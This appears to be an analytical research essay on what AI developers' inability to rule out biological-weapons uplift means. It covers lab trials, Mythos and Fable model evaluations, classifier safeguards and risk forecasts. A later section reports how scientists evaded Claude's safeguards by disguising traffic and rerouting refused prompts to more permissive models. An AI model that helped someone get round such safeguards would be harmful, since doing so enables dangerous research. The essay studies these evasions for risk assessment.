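The work imitated reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells healthy through three rounds of growth, assemble two rings of DNA without errors, and get cells to produce the virus. The researchers told them the goals but nothing about the methods, and participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples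 didn't know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not show whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a cut in the success rate of about three-quarters to an increase of 2.6 times.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, many more than did. They calculated that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

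These figures show roughly how much a sceptical reader should lower their probability that the capability is present. Suppose that a model above the threshold would double a novice's odds of finishing. The trial would then have found no significant difference 64% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time for a model that made no difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.67, which lowers a 20% probability of capability to 14%. If a model above the threshold would triple the odds, the same result lowers the 20% to 7%. The trial is evidence against the capability in the models it used, but it doesn't come close to ruling the capability out under either assumption.

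Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the model group had completed 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. No developer's threshold specifies what multiple would count as "significant" help, so even if the figure were exactly 1.4, it would be unclear whether it qualified.

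The chat logs may explain why the models didn't help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded an image, although judging cells by eye is a large part of the work. The group with access had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could spend far longer learning.

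Novices have shown larger gains from using models on written questions than in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. On SecureBio's virology questions, their accuracy rose from 5% to 28%, above the expert virologists' average of 22%. If written questions were a good stand-in for laboratory work, a gain of that size should have been visible in the laboratory trial too. The difference supports the view that many harmless models would do well on such questions, though the trial's mid-2025 models and inexperienced users may explain part of it.

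The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project, as an attacker would have to do, and its DNA task was simpler than real DNA work. A clear positive result would therefore have shown that models help with important laboratory skills, but would not by itself have shown that they help someone make a weapon.

### The Mythos 5 trials

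CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic ran three exercises on this with Mythos 5, and all of them ended in written plans.

| Exercise | Who took part | Comparison without the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against a crop disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | None | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
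| Plans for a catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user | None reported | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Plans involving a novel chemical agent | Ten chemists working alone | Three of the ten had only the internet | Moderate uplift, and plans that were plausible on paper but had unsolved problems of physics and scale |

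The crop exercise provided the strongest evidence for CB-2. The teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of the rice blast fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world leaders in closely related research, and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans for scientific quality and feasibility, and estimated that teams without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce them.

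Anthropic took the result as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but all six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been without it. Alternatively, the task may have rewarded broad reading and clear writing more than deep knowledge of rice blast, or the generalists may have had better AI experts as partners.

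Six teams is also a very small sample. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). So the result is consistent with the two groups being about equal, and is no reason to think that generalists with the model are better than specialists with it. Rough equality would still be worrying if specialists would normally be far ahead.

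Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, mainly because of two weaknesses that appeared in several exercises. The model was good at combining and extending published knowledge but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. It also showed poor strategic judgement. It went ahead with plans after noticing flaws in them, gave optimistic timelines that reviewers forced it to revise, and overlooked how errors add up across a long project. CB-2 requires a model to stand in for the specialist from design through to deployment, which a model with these weaknesses would not do well.

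This argument is reasonable, and it depends on the weaknesses coming from the model rather than from how people used it. Anthropic expected that better prompting and tools could probably fix some of the other problems, such as invented citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. It did not say the same about weak ideas or poor judgement, the weaknesses on which it based its verdict.

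Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. It said it knew this pattern best from software engineering and believed it holds in biology too. That is probably true, but the trials didn't measure it.

### What result would have counted as crossing

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they thought the verdict depended too heavily on the opinions of a few experts. Fewer than ten may have taken part in some of the evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, replacing one or two could change the overall result. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities.

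The reviewers were also concerned about weak elicitation in a test where a model studies measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The reviewers estimated that this budget was worth considerably less than the human time.

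Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 suggest that the standard setup didn't produce the model's best performance. The model did better on nearly every measure in a variant with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from. The variant changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the larger budget mattered by itself.

In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that the model does not cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of a series of commentaries on system cards, quotes the results of that round's team exercises. One involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare earths.

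A team with phage expertise wrote the highest-rated report. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports, up from 8.4 for the reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. In the phage exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earths exercise.

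The tasks in June were different, so the drop from between 40 and 95 days to 15 doesn't mean that the newer model helped less. The participants' statements don't prove uplift, because they are guesses about what people could have done, and no group tried the task without the model. The statements are also about speed. A model that turns three weeks of reading into two days is very useful to a team that already has the expertise, but CB-2 is about replacing the expertise. The feasibility scores are a more direct measure of that, and they were low.

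Specialists also came out ahead in both rounds after June, so the generalists' success with Mythos 5 looks more like chance in a sample of six teams than a lasting change.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much higher the scores would have had to be to change it. The scores rise a little with each model, and each time the company decides they are not yet high enough. He doubted that this method would catch a real step change in advance.

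The complaint is fair. For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic had said which grades from its specialists would count as a signal of CB-2. In the June card, it set marks for the automated tests but none for the crop exercise, which turned out to matter more. The definition has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Without a mark set in advance, a reader can't tell whether a "no" means that the model was far from the threshold or that the company hadn't decided where the threshold was.

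Anthropic could run a more convincing test by adding specialist teams that work without the model, and stating beforehand how close generalists with the model would have to come to them. It could also ask a laboratory to build some of the designs and find out whether they work, which can be done safely for a phage that kills harmful bacteria, though not for a weapon. If generalists with a model repeatedly produced working designs that otherwise only a few specialists could have made, it would be fair to say that the model "has the capability", at least for the design stage.

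### How earlier failed rule-outs turned out

OpenAI was unsure about Astra for 25 days, until it announced on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra turned out to have the capability that the first tests had not ruled out, at least by OpenAI's reading of the definition. Someone who had dismissed the August statement as corporate caution would have been wrong.

No one established whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the capability before the industry moved on to stronger models. Astra's exploits don't show that the February warning was right, because Astra is a much stronger model. On one set of 22 hacking challenges, Astra solved ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, solved one. OpenAI has since retired its tests for High capability in cybersecurity because they are saturated.

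The laboratory trial also provides evidence about two of the models its participants could use. One was Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had been unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 a month before the trial began. The other was OpenAI's o3, which Ryan Greenblatt had thought 35% likely to be above the threshold. If either model had been able to greatly improve a novice's chances, some sign of it would probably have appeared, so the results make it less likely that these models were above the threshold. The results aren't conclusive for either model, because participants switched freely between models and many used them poorly, whereas Greenblatt's estimate was for a model that skilled people had prompted well.

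The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and the models they mostly used were at least eight months old when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The newest models also score far higher than o3 on SecureBio's virology questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

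A positive result would have stayed relevant for longer. If novices had done far better with Opus 4, there would be little reason to expect them to do worse with a stronger successor, provided testers had removed its refusals. A null result applies only to the models in the trial and to weaker ones, so researchers have to repeat the trial as models improve, which is expensive. By the usual formula, a trial with success rates as low as these would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. That is over four times the size of the Active Site trial, which took up a laboratory for eight weeks.

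## Why added safeguards are not a finding of danger

A developer usually can't wait for a laboratory trial with hundreds of participants before releasing a new model. It has to decide whether to add safeguards knowing only that its tests did not rule the capability out. The right choice depends on how likely the capability is and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. A developer can therefore be right to add safeguards to a model that probably lacks the capability.

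### When to act on a small probability

The standard rule for such decisions comes from weather forecasting. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper that traces the rule back to the early twentieth century, gives the example of ice on a road. If ice forms and nobody has prepared, the user loses an amount L. Preparing costs C, whether or not the ice comes. If p is the probability of ice, the user can expect to lose p × L on average by doing nothing and C by preparing. Preparing is the better choice when

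p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

For an AI model, p is the probability that it has the dangerous capability. C is the total burden of the safeguards, including engineers' time, lost customers and legitimate research the model won't help with. L is the average loss that the safeguards would *prevent* if the capability is real, which is less than the total harm the model might do. For example, Anthropic thought that a determined state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected biology skills of Claude Mythos 5, perhaps by stealing the model's weights. A filter on customers' requests doesn't prevent theft, so harm from theft is not part of L when a company decides whether to add one.

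Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an average loss of $500 million if the model has the capability. Because $10 million is 2% of $500 million, adding the safeguards is right whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 2%. At 5%, they would prevent an expected loss of $25 million. A developer with 100 such models, each with a 5% chance of having the capability, would be right to add safeguards to all of them, even though about 95 would not have it.

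An observer who knew these figures and saw the safeguards would learn only that the developer put the probability above 2%, so it could be 3% or 90%. Real observers know less, because developers don't publish their estimates of the cost and the loss. If the loss were 500 times the cost, the developer should add safeguards once the probability passed 0.2%. If it were five times the cost, the threshold would be 20%. Expensive safeguards are therefore better evidence of serious worry than cheap ones. Safeguards are also better evidence when they come from a company that cares much more about its own sales than about harm to strangers, because it would act only at a higher probability.

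Added safeguards may not be a response to test results. A developer that sees a 5% chance that its model is dangerous should plan to add them before it runs any tests. If the tests can't rule out the danger, the plan stays in place, and only a clearance would change it. If testers can clear half of harmless models and wrongly clear 2% of dangerous ones, a clearance lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 0.2%. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next top model before it knew how that model would score.

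Readers can easily read too much into a company's caution. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, labels the CB-1 threshold "Likely Crossed", though Anthropic itself would not say with confidence that the model had crossed it.

### Restrictions on Fable 5 without a CB-2 verdict

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has more safeguards, went to the public. Anthropic judged that the underlying model did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but still stopped Fable 5 from answering most questions about biology and chemistry.

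Anthropic gave its reasons in a launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons but was "no longer certain" that this was enough. Models had become better at real scientific work, and the company was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with dangerous research. Fable 5 therefore came with new classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

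Anthropic has since reached the same CB-2 verdict on other models and restricted them differently.

| Public model, 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2 | Expanded biology restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June | Treated as having it | Not crossed | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Treated as having it | Not crossed | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Judged to have it | Not crossed | Yes |

Opus 5 got the same two verdicts as Fable 5, but it later became the model that answers the biology questions Fable 5 isn't allowed to answer. In September Anthropic acknowledged that it had "conservatively expanded" the safeguards on its strongest models without giving them the CB-2 designation. Knowing either a model's verdicts or its safeguards therefore isn't enough to work out the other.

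Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is a positive claim about what the model can do, but helping an expert team is a lesser ability than CB-2. Anthropic imposed the restrictions because it believed the model had the lesser ability and was unsure whether it had the greater one. Readers can learn this only from the company's stated reasons, because the same restrictions would have made sense on much weaker evidence.

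### What the biology block cost

On average, the safeguards seemed to affect users little. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Both figures cover all the safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, and neither shows how much the effect varied between users. A biologist could hardly use the model for work, though a programmer might never notice the biology block.

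Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task, and the blocking became a running joke.

Lost research may matter more than annoyance. Anthropic said in the launch post that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. If outside researchers could do the same, keeping the model from them would be a large loss, and nobody should assume that a block this broad would prevent harm 50 times as great. If the harm prevented would be only five times as great as the loss, the block is justified only when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 20%.

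The block was so broad partly because the classifier was crude. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that it could have delayed the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, but it preferred to release Fable 5 sooner with almost all biology blocked. The breadth of the block is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous Anthropic thought the model was.

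The August post said that Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, and that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. If nearly all of that drop came from harmless requests, as Anthropic's account implies, roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that the original classifier stopped did not need stopping. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists need special access to use the stronger model for drug development.

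Anthropic loosened the block without finding the model safe, just as it had imposed the block without finding that the model had crossed CB-2. In the same post, it wrote that its assessments "show that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. Its view of the model had not softened, but it thought it had found a way to prevent most of the same harm with fewer drawbacks. Outsiders can check whether the drawbacks are fewer, but not whether the new classifier prevents most of the harm, because Anthropic said it would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use requests but gave no figure for how many it now misses.

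### Why "not crossed" is the easier verdict

The CB-2 verdict did not oblige Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. This is the main criticism in an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026. Since nobody can ethically test the whole path to a weapon, developers have only partial evidence. They need evidence covering nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it has not. The essay argues that this favours "not crossed" verdicts even when everyone acts in good faith. After such a verdict, protection depends on the developer's discretion, since no trigger agreed in advance requires it.

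Simple arithmetic supports the first part of this argument. Suppose that building a weapon requires five steps and that evaluators are 85% confident the model can handle each one. If their doubts about the steps are independent, they should be only 44% confident that it can handle all five (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). They would correctly report that the model probably falls short of the threshold, even though they think it can probably handle each step individually.

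That verdict isn't biased, because a threshold that requires all five steps is harder to meet. But it would be a mistake to use it to decide whether to add safeguards. In the example with a 50-to-1 ratio, the developer should act at a probability of 2%, and 44% is 22 times that. A best judgement about whether a model meets a threshold changes only at 50%, which is far too high for a decision about preventing a catastrophe.

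The essay is less convincing where it blames the untestable end result. CB-1 also ends in a weapon that nobody can ethically build as a test, yet Anthropic presumes that its strong models have CB-1. The difference between CB-1 and CB-2 is the burden of proof. Anthropic dropped its "act as though" rule in February 2026 and did not replace it with anything comparable for CB-2.

### Intermediate warning levels

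The essay proposes keeping thresholds like CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Each warning level would concern one bottleneck, such as planning or laboratory execution, and would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model or how much human correction the model's work needs. The developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers stronger protection, and would have to justify *not* acting after such a result. The essay does not propose specific levels and accepts that people would still have to use judgement.

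Anthropic's 2026 results can be used to test some possible trigger levels. One, based on the crop-disease exercise, would be met if most generalist teams beat every specialist team. Mythos 5 would have met it in June, but Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic considered modestly more capable, would not have met it in September. Yet the September graders could not reliably tell the generalists' work from the specialists', and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure.

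The exercise has too few teams for this trigger to work well. If a model made generalists exactly as good as specialists, which would deserve a warning, an exercise with six teams would set off the trigger only about one time in five. "Graders can't tell the groups apart" would be a better trigger, though with so few teams it could also go off because the graders had too little to compare.

Automated tests avoid that problem, but they stop distinguishing between models once all of them pass. In one test, models predict whether altered virus shells will assemble correctly, and Anthropic's preset mark is to beat a specialised protein model by reasoning alone. Every Claude model Anthropic tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward has done so, so using that mark as a warning level would not have helped the company decide when to restrict Fable 5.

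A test of RNA design comes closer to what the essay proposes. Anthropic used the scores of 57 skilled people to set two marks in advance. The first is beating three-quarters of them on average, and the second is beating the best of them. Mythos 5 passed the first mark on both parts of the task, and one of its eight attempts at designing a sequence beat the best human. Anthropic therefore already has staged marks of this kind, but it has not committed to do anything when a model passes one.

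Such a mark works only if testers bring out the model's full ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* puts the price of the model's token allowance in this test at $50, and a well-funded attacker could spend far more. The review, like the essay, calls for new tests aimed at the bottlenecks to catastrophic harm.

The amount of human correction is harder to use. Mythos 5.1 almost never invents citations, an error that is easy to check, but it sometimes misstates what a real paper found, and only someone who knows the field is likely to notice. A falling number of corrections could therefore mean that the model makes fewer mistakes or that people catch fewer of them.

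These faults are a reason to use several triggers, repeat the same tasks with each model and recruit more teams. They matter less for safeguards that impose little burden. If a developer should act when the probability that a model has the capability reaches 2%, and its starting estimate is 1%, a result with a likelihood ratio of about 2 is enough, so even a weak test can justify a narrow filter. A block on most of biology needs stronger evidence because it is more burdensome. The best argument for having several levels is that each safeguard could have a trigger suited to the burden it imposes.

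A commitment made in advance also has to last, and a company that writes its own warning levels could revise them as easily as Anthropic has revised its other rules. The levels would help outsiders mainly by making revisions visible. They might also lead to a new kind of misleading headline, such as "model reaches warning level", unless developers named each level after the result that triggers it.

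### The publicity objection

The Fable 5 launch post shows why some people suspect that companies classify their models as dangerous for publicity. Anthropic described the model's risks alongside its prices, benchmark records and praise from customers, and it used the virus-shell test both to show promise for gene therapy and to warn of misuse. The product page for a later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, explains the restrictions by saying that capabilities in areas like biology are "advanced enough that they could be misused", which both warns about the model and promotes it.

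If companies benefit from the publicity that safeguards bring, that publicity lowers the net cost of safeguards and could even make them profitable. A company would then add them even when the probability that its model has the dangerous capability is close to zero, so their presence would be even weaker evidence of danger. But a publicity motive doesn't imply that the model lacks the capability, because a company may also profit from a true warning.

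Anthropic's documents only partly fit the suspicion. On launch day, it told customers that Mythos 5 was its first model to "consistently produce novel, compelling scientific hypotheses". In the system card, it gave the model's lack of novel ideas as a main reason for the CB-2 verdict. Both statements may be true, since the first came from comparing the model's molecular biology hypotheses with those of weaker Claude models, and the second came from planning exercises and expert probing. But a company that wanted the most frightening classification could have used the first statement to justify it. A harsher reading is that Anthropic emphasised the ability when selling the model and the weakness when a finding of ability would have counted against the company.

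The safeguards also made the product worse for paying customers, which a company seeking only publicity would try to avoid. This is only moderate evidence that the company was sincere, because the safeguards affected fewer than one session in twenty.

The main reply to the objection is that waiting for proof can mean waiting for harm. OpenAI could get proof of Astra's hacking ability safely, but for a biological weapon the only conclusive proof might be an attack. In the $10 million example, a developer that thought the capability 20% likely but still waited would accept an expected loss of $100 million to save $10 million. A developer can also undo a mistaken restriction, as Anthropic partly did within two months, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread.

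This reply justifies the safeguards but not dramatic language about them. A developer that puts the chance at 5% can add the same filter and tell the public its estimate.

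## From capability to the probability of harm

Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-three chance that its model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. A 20% prior would rise to about that level after a middling test failed to rule the capability out. The chance of harm also depends on how likely an attack is if the model has the capability, and how likely it is if the model doesn't.

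Researchers have only rough estimates of either. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, found that existing studies were new, often speculative, or weak in their methods. Several groups have since published estimates, all uncertain.

### The steps to an epidemic

A capable model leads to a catastrophe only if several other things happen. Someone has to set out to cause mass deaths. That person has to get past the safeguards, obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, and succeed in the laboratory. The pathogen then has to spread. Even then, the model made a difference only if the attacker would have failed without it.

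*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates most of these steps for one scenario, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimate starts with the number of people who have the education and money to try. The next factors are the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also get the materials and avoid the police, the share who would want to do it in a given year, and the chance that a release turns into an epidemic.

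By this estimate, about 89,000 people in the world could already do the technical part, but hardly any would want to. Righetti put the share who would try in a given year at 0.3 per million among biologists with a laboratory PhD, and at 0.03 per million among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. A release would have about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. Multiplying everything gives an annual probability of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

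Righetti then asked what would change if a trial showed that AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make an influenza virus, and if AI could also help attackers draw up a workable plan. The number of people who could do the technical part would rise elevenfold, to about 981,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic would rise to about 1%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without these AI abilities and 0.6% with them.

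So even if AI certainly has these abilities, by Righetti's estimates there would be no such epidemic in 99 years out of 100. The risk is still large because one epidemic could kill millions. Righetti put the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year.

This model depends on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti drew on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters to estimate that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. An AI that helps only people willing to spend a year in a home laboratory therefore adds few attackers. Most of the others would already have given up or turned to something easier, such as explosives.

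What an attacker could do without AI also matters. Righetti thought that about 20% of biologists with laboratory PhDs could already make a virus in a laboratory, and that AI might raise this to 40%. If one of them succeeded with a model's help, there would be about a 50% chance that they would have failed without it.

Righetti's 1% is the risk before anyone adds safeguards in response. Developers have safeguards, usually in several layers. In a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic listed classifiers that check requests in real time, later monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security for the model's weights.

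### Five worrying cases

Whether anyone will try to cause harm is one of the hardest steps to estimate, and tests of a model can't help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes this point and offers a different kind of evidence, the five cases of worrying biological research that Axios and other outlets reported in September.

| Research | Claude's part in it, according to Anthropic |
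|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research write-ups |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, analysis and writing, all from weaker models |
| Immune-evasion genes in the virus family that includes smallpox | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
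| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them | Largely unhindered by the classifier |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national programme | Largely unhindered, and the user asked Claude to keep progress reports vague |

The cases show that trained scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude want to use it for research that could also serve a weapons programme, and that they or their suppliers go to some trouble to get it. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised the origin of its traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator was back within days. The operator also built a system that sent prompts to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would probably refuse them.

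The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Account bans didn't last. The classifiers did better in the areas they cover. They blocked the chikungunya application and limited the bird flu researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose help Anthropic described as mainly clerical. They allowed the toxin work because they are designed to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

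None of this shows that anyone tried to make a weapon. Anthropic wrote that the people involved are working scientists and that it does not assert they intended harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He added that all the pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The scientists may have evaded Anthropic's controls to keep their work secret, or because they were ambitious and wanted the best tools.

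The cases don't provide a rate of attempts either, because Anthropic chose the most notable examples and nobody knows how many cases it missed. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The users in these cases also differ from the people in many risk models. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, and Righetti's scenario excludes states, while these users were professional scientists, several of them with state support. A modeller who used these cases to raise the estimated chance that a novice will attempt an attack would be relying on evidence about professionals. The cases are more relevant to CB-2, the threshold for well-funded teams, but no misuse case in biology involved the Mythos or Fable models, for which it is a close call whether they reach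 that threshold.

Some coverage described the research as weapons development. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not said. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) was closer to the source because it included the word "possible".

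### Averaging over the doubt

The probability of harm after a failed rule-out is an average of the probability with the capability and the probability without it, weighted by how likely each case is. With C for the capability and F for a failed rule-out, as before, and H for harm:

P(H | F) = P(C | F) × P(H | C) + P(not C | F) × P(H | not C)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

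With a one-in-three chance of the capability, the average is

(1/3 × 1.5%) + (2/3 × 0.3%) = 0.5% + 0.2% = 0.7%.

A reader who takes "cannot rule out" to mean "has the capability" would put the annual risk at 1.5%, about twice the estimate of 0.7%, while one who takes it to mean there is nothing to worry about would put it at 0.3%, less than half the estimate. The possible capability adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk. If each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the added risk means at least 400 expected deaths a year, which would justify considerable spending on safeguards that could prevent most of them.

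The formula omits the way a failed rule-out can lower the risk by prompting developers to add safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies and governments also took certain protective measures. A dangerous model may therefore do less harm if testers cannot clear it and its developer adds safeguards than if testers clear it by mistake.

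The 0.3% is also higher than the risk without the capability, because it is the experts' overall forecast for 2028 and includes whatever chance they saw that AI would reach that level in time. Most of them expected this only after 2030, so the difference is probably small. If they had put the chance at 10%, the risk without the capability would be about 0.17%, and the weighted average would be 0.6% instead of 0.7%.

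### The condition behind the 1.5%

The 1.5% forecast is conditional on a test score, whereas a developer's threshold is about what people can do with a model. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already met that condition in April 2025, years earlier than most participants had expected. Applying the forecast literally therefore means using 1.5% without weighting it. The one-in-three chance, however, is the chance that a model can significantly help a novice make a weapon, and the example uses the 1.5% as a stand-in for the risk if it can.

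That stand-in could be too low. An expert who doubted that good test answers would help novices in a laboratory would already have lowered their forecast, so weighting it by one-third would count the same doubt twice. But experts gave a similar figure, 1.25%, when asked to assume that half of non-experts could actually make the virus, so they don't seem to have discounted the test score much.

A later survey gives better reason to think that the 1.5% is too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. By then o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median forecast was again 0.3%. If the test score made an epidemic five times as likely, this panel should have given a higher number. The panel was made up of different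 people, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, forecasters may react more strongly to a milestone they imagine than to one that has already happened.

Parry and colleagues also told participants the results of the novice laboratory trial, in which access to models had made no clear difference. The median forecast among those who answered both surveys fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The researchers then asked about conditions closer to a developer's threshold. If 25% of novices with newer models completed the core tasks in a repeat of the trial, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, the median forecast was 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%.

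The table applies the same one-in-three weight to each forecast.

| Forecast | Condition | Annual risk without it | Annual risk with it | Average at one in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.62% |
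| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, with protective measures | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.33% |
| Parry and colleagues | 25% of novices with models succeed, and 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.43% |
| Righetti | Ten in a hundred more science graduates can make influenza virus, and AI helps with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.43% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Righetti counted only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start and that kill more than 10,000 people, while Parry and colleagues included accidental releases and outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The weight should also differ between rows. Failing to rule out a capability might leave a one-in-three chance that a model gives novices significant help, but a far smaller chance that it enables half of them to make a virus.

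The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Weighting by the chance of the capability roughly halves the estimate in the first row, whereas choosing a different forecaster could change it a hundredfold. The weighting is still worth doing because it corrects a known mistake, but the forecasts are too imprecise to support a distinction between 0.6% and 0.7%.

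### Models that turn test scores into risk

Another approach estimates risk directly from test scores, without using a threshold. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for the research organisation SaferAI in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest a model could solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with that model's help. The five tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had needed seven minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest.

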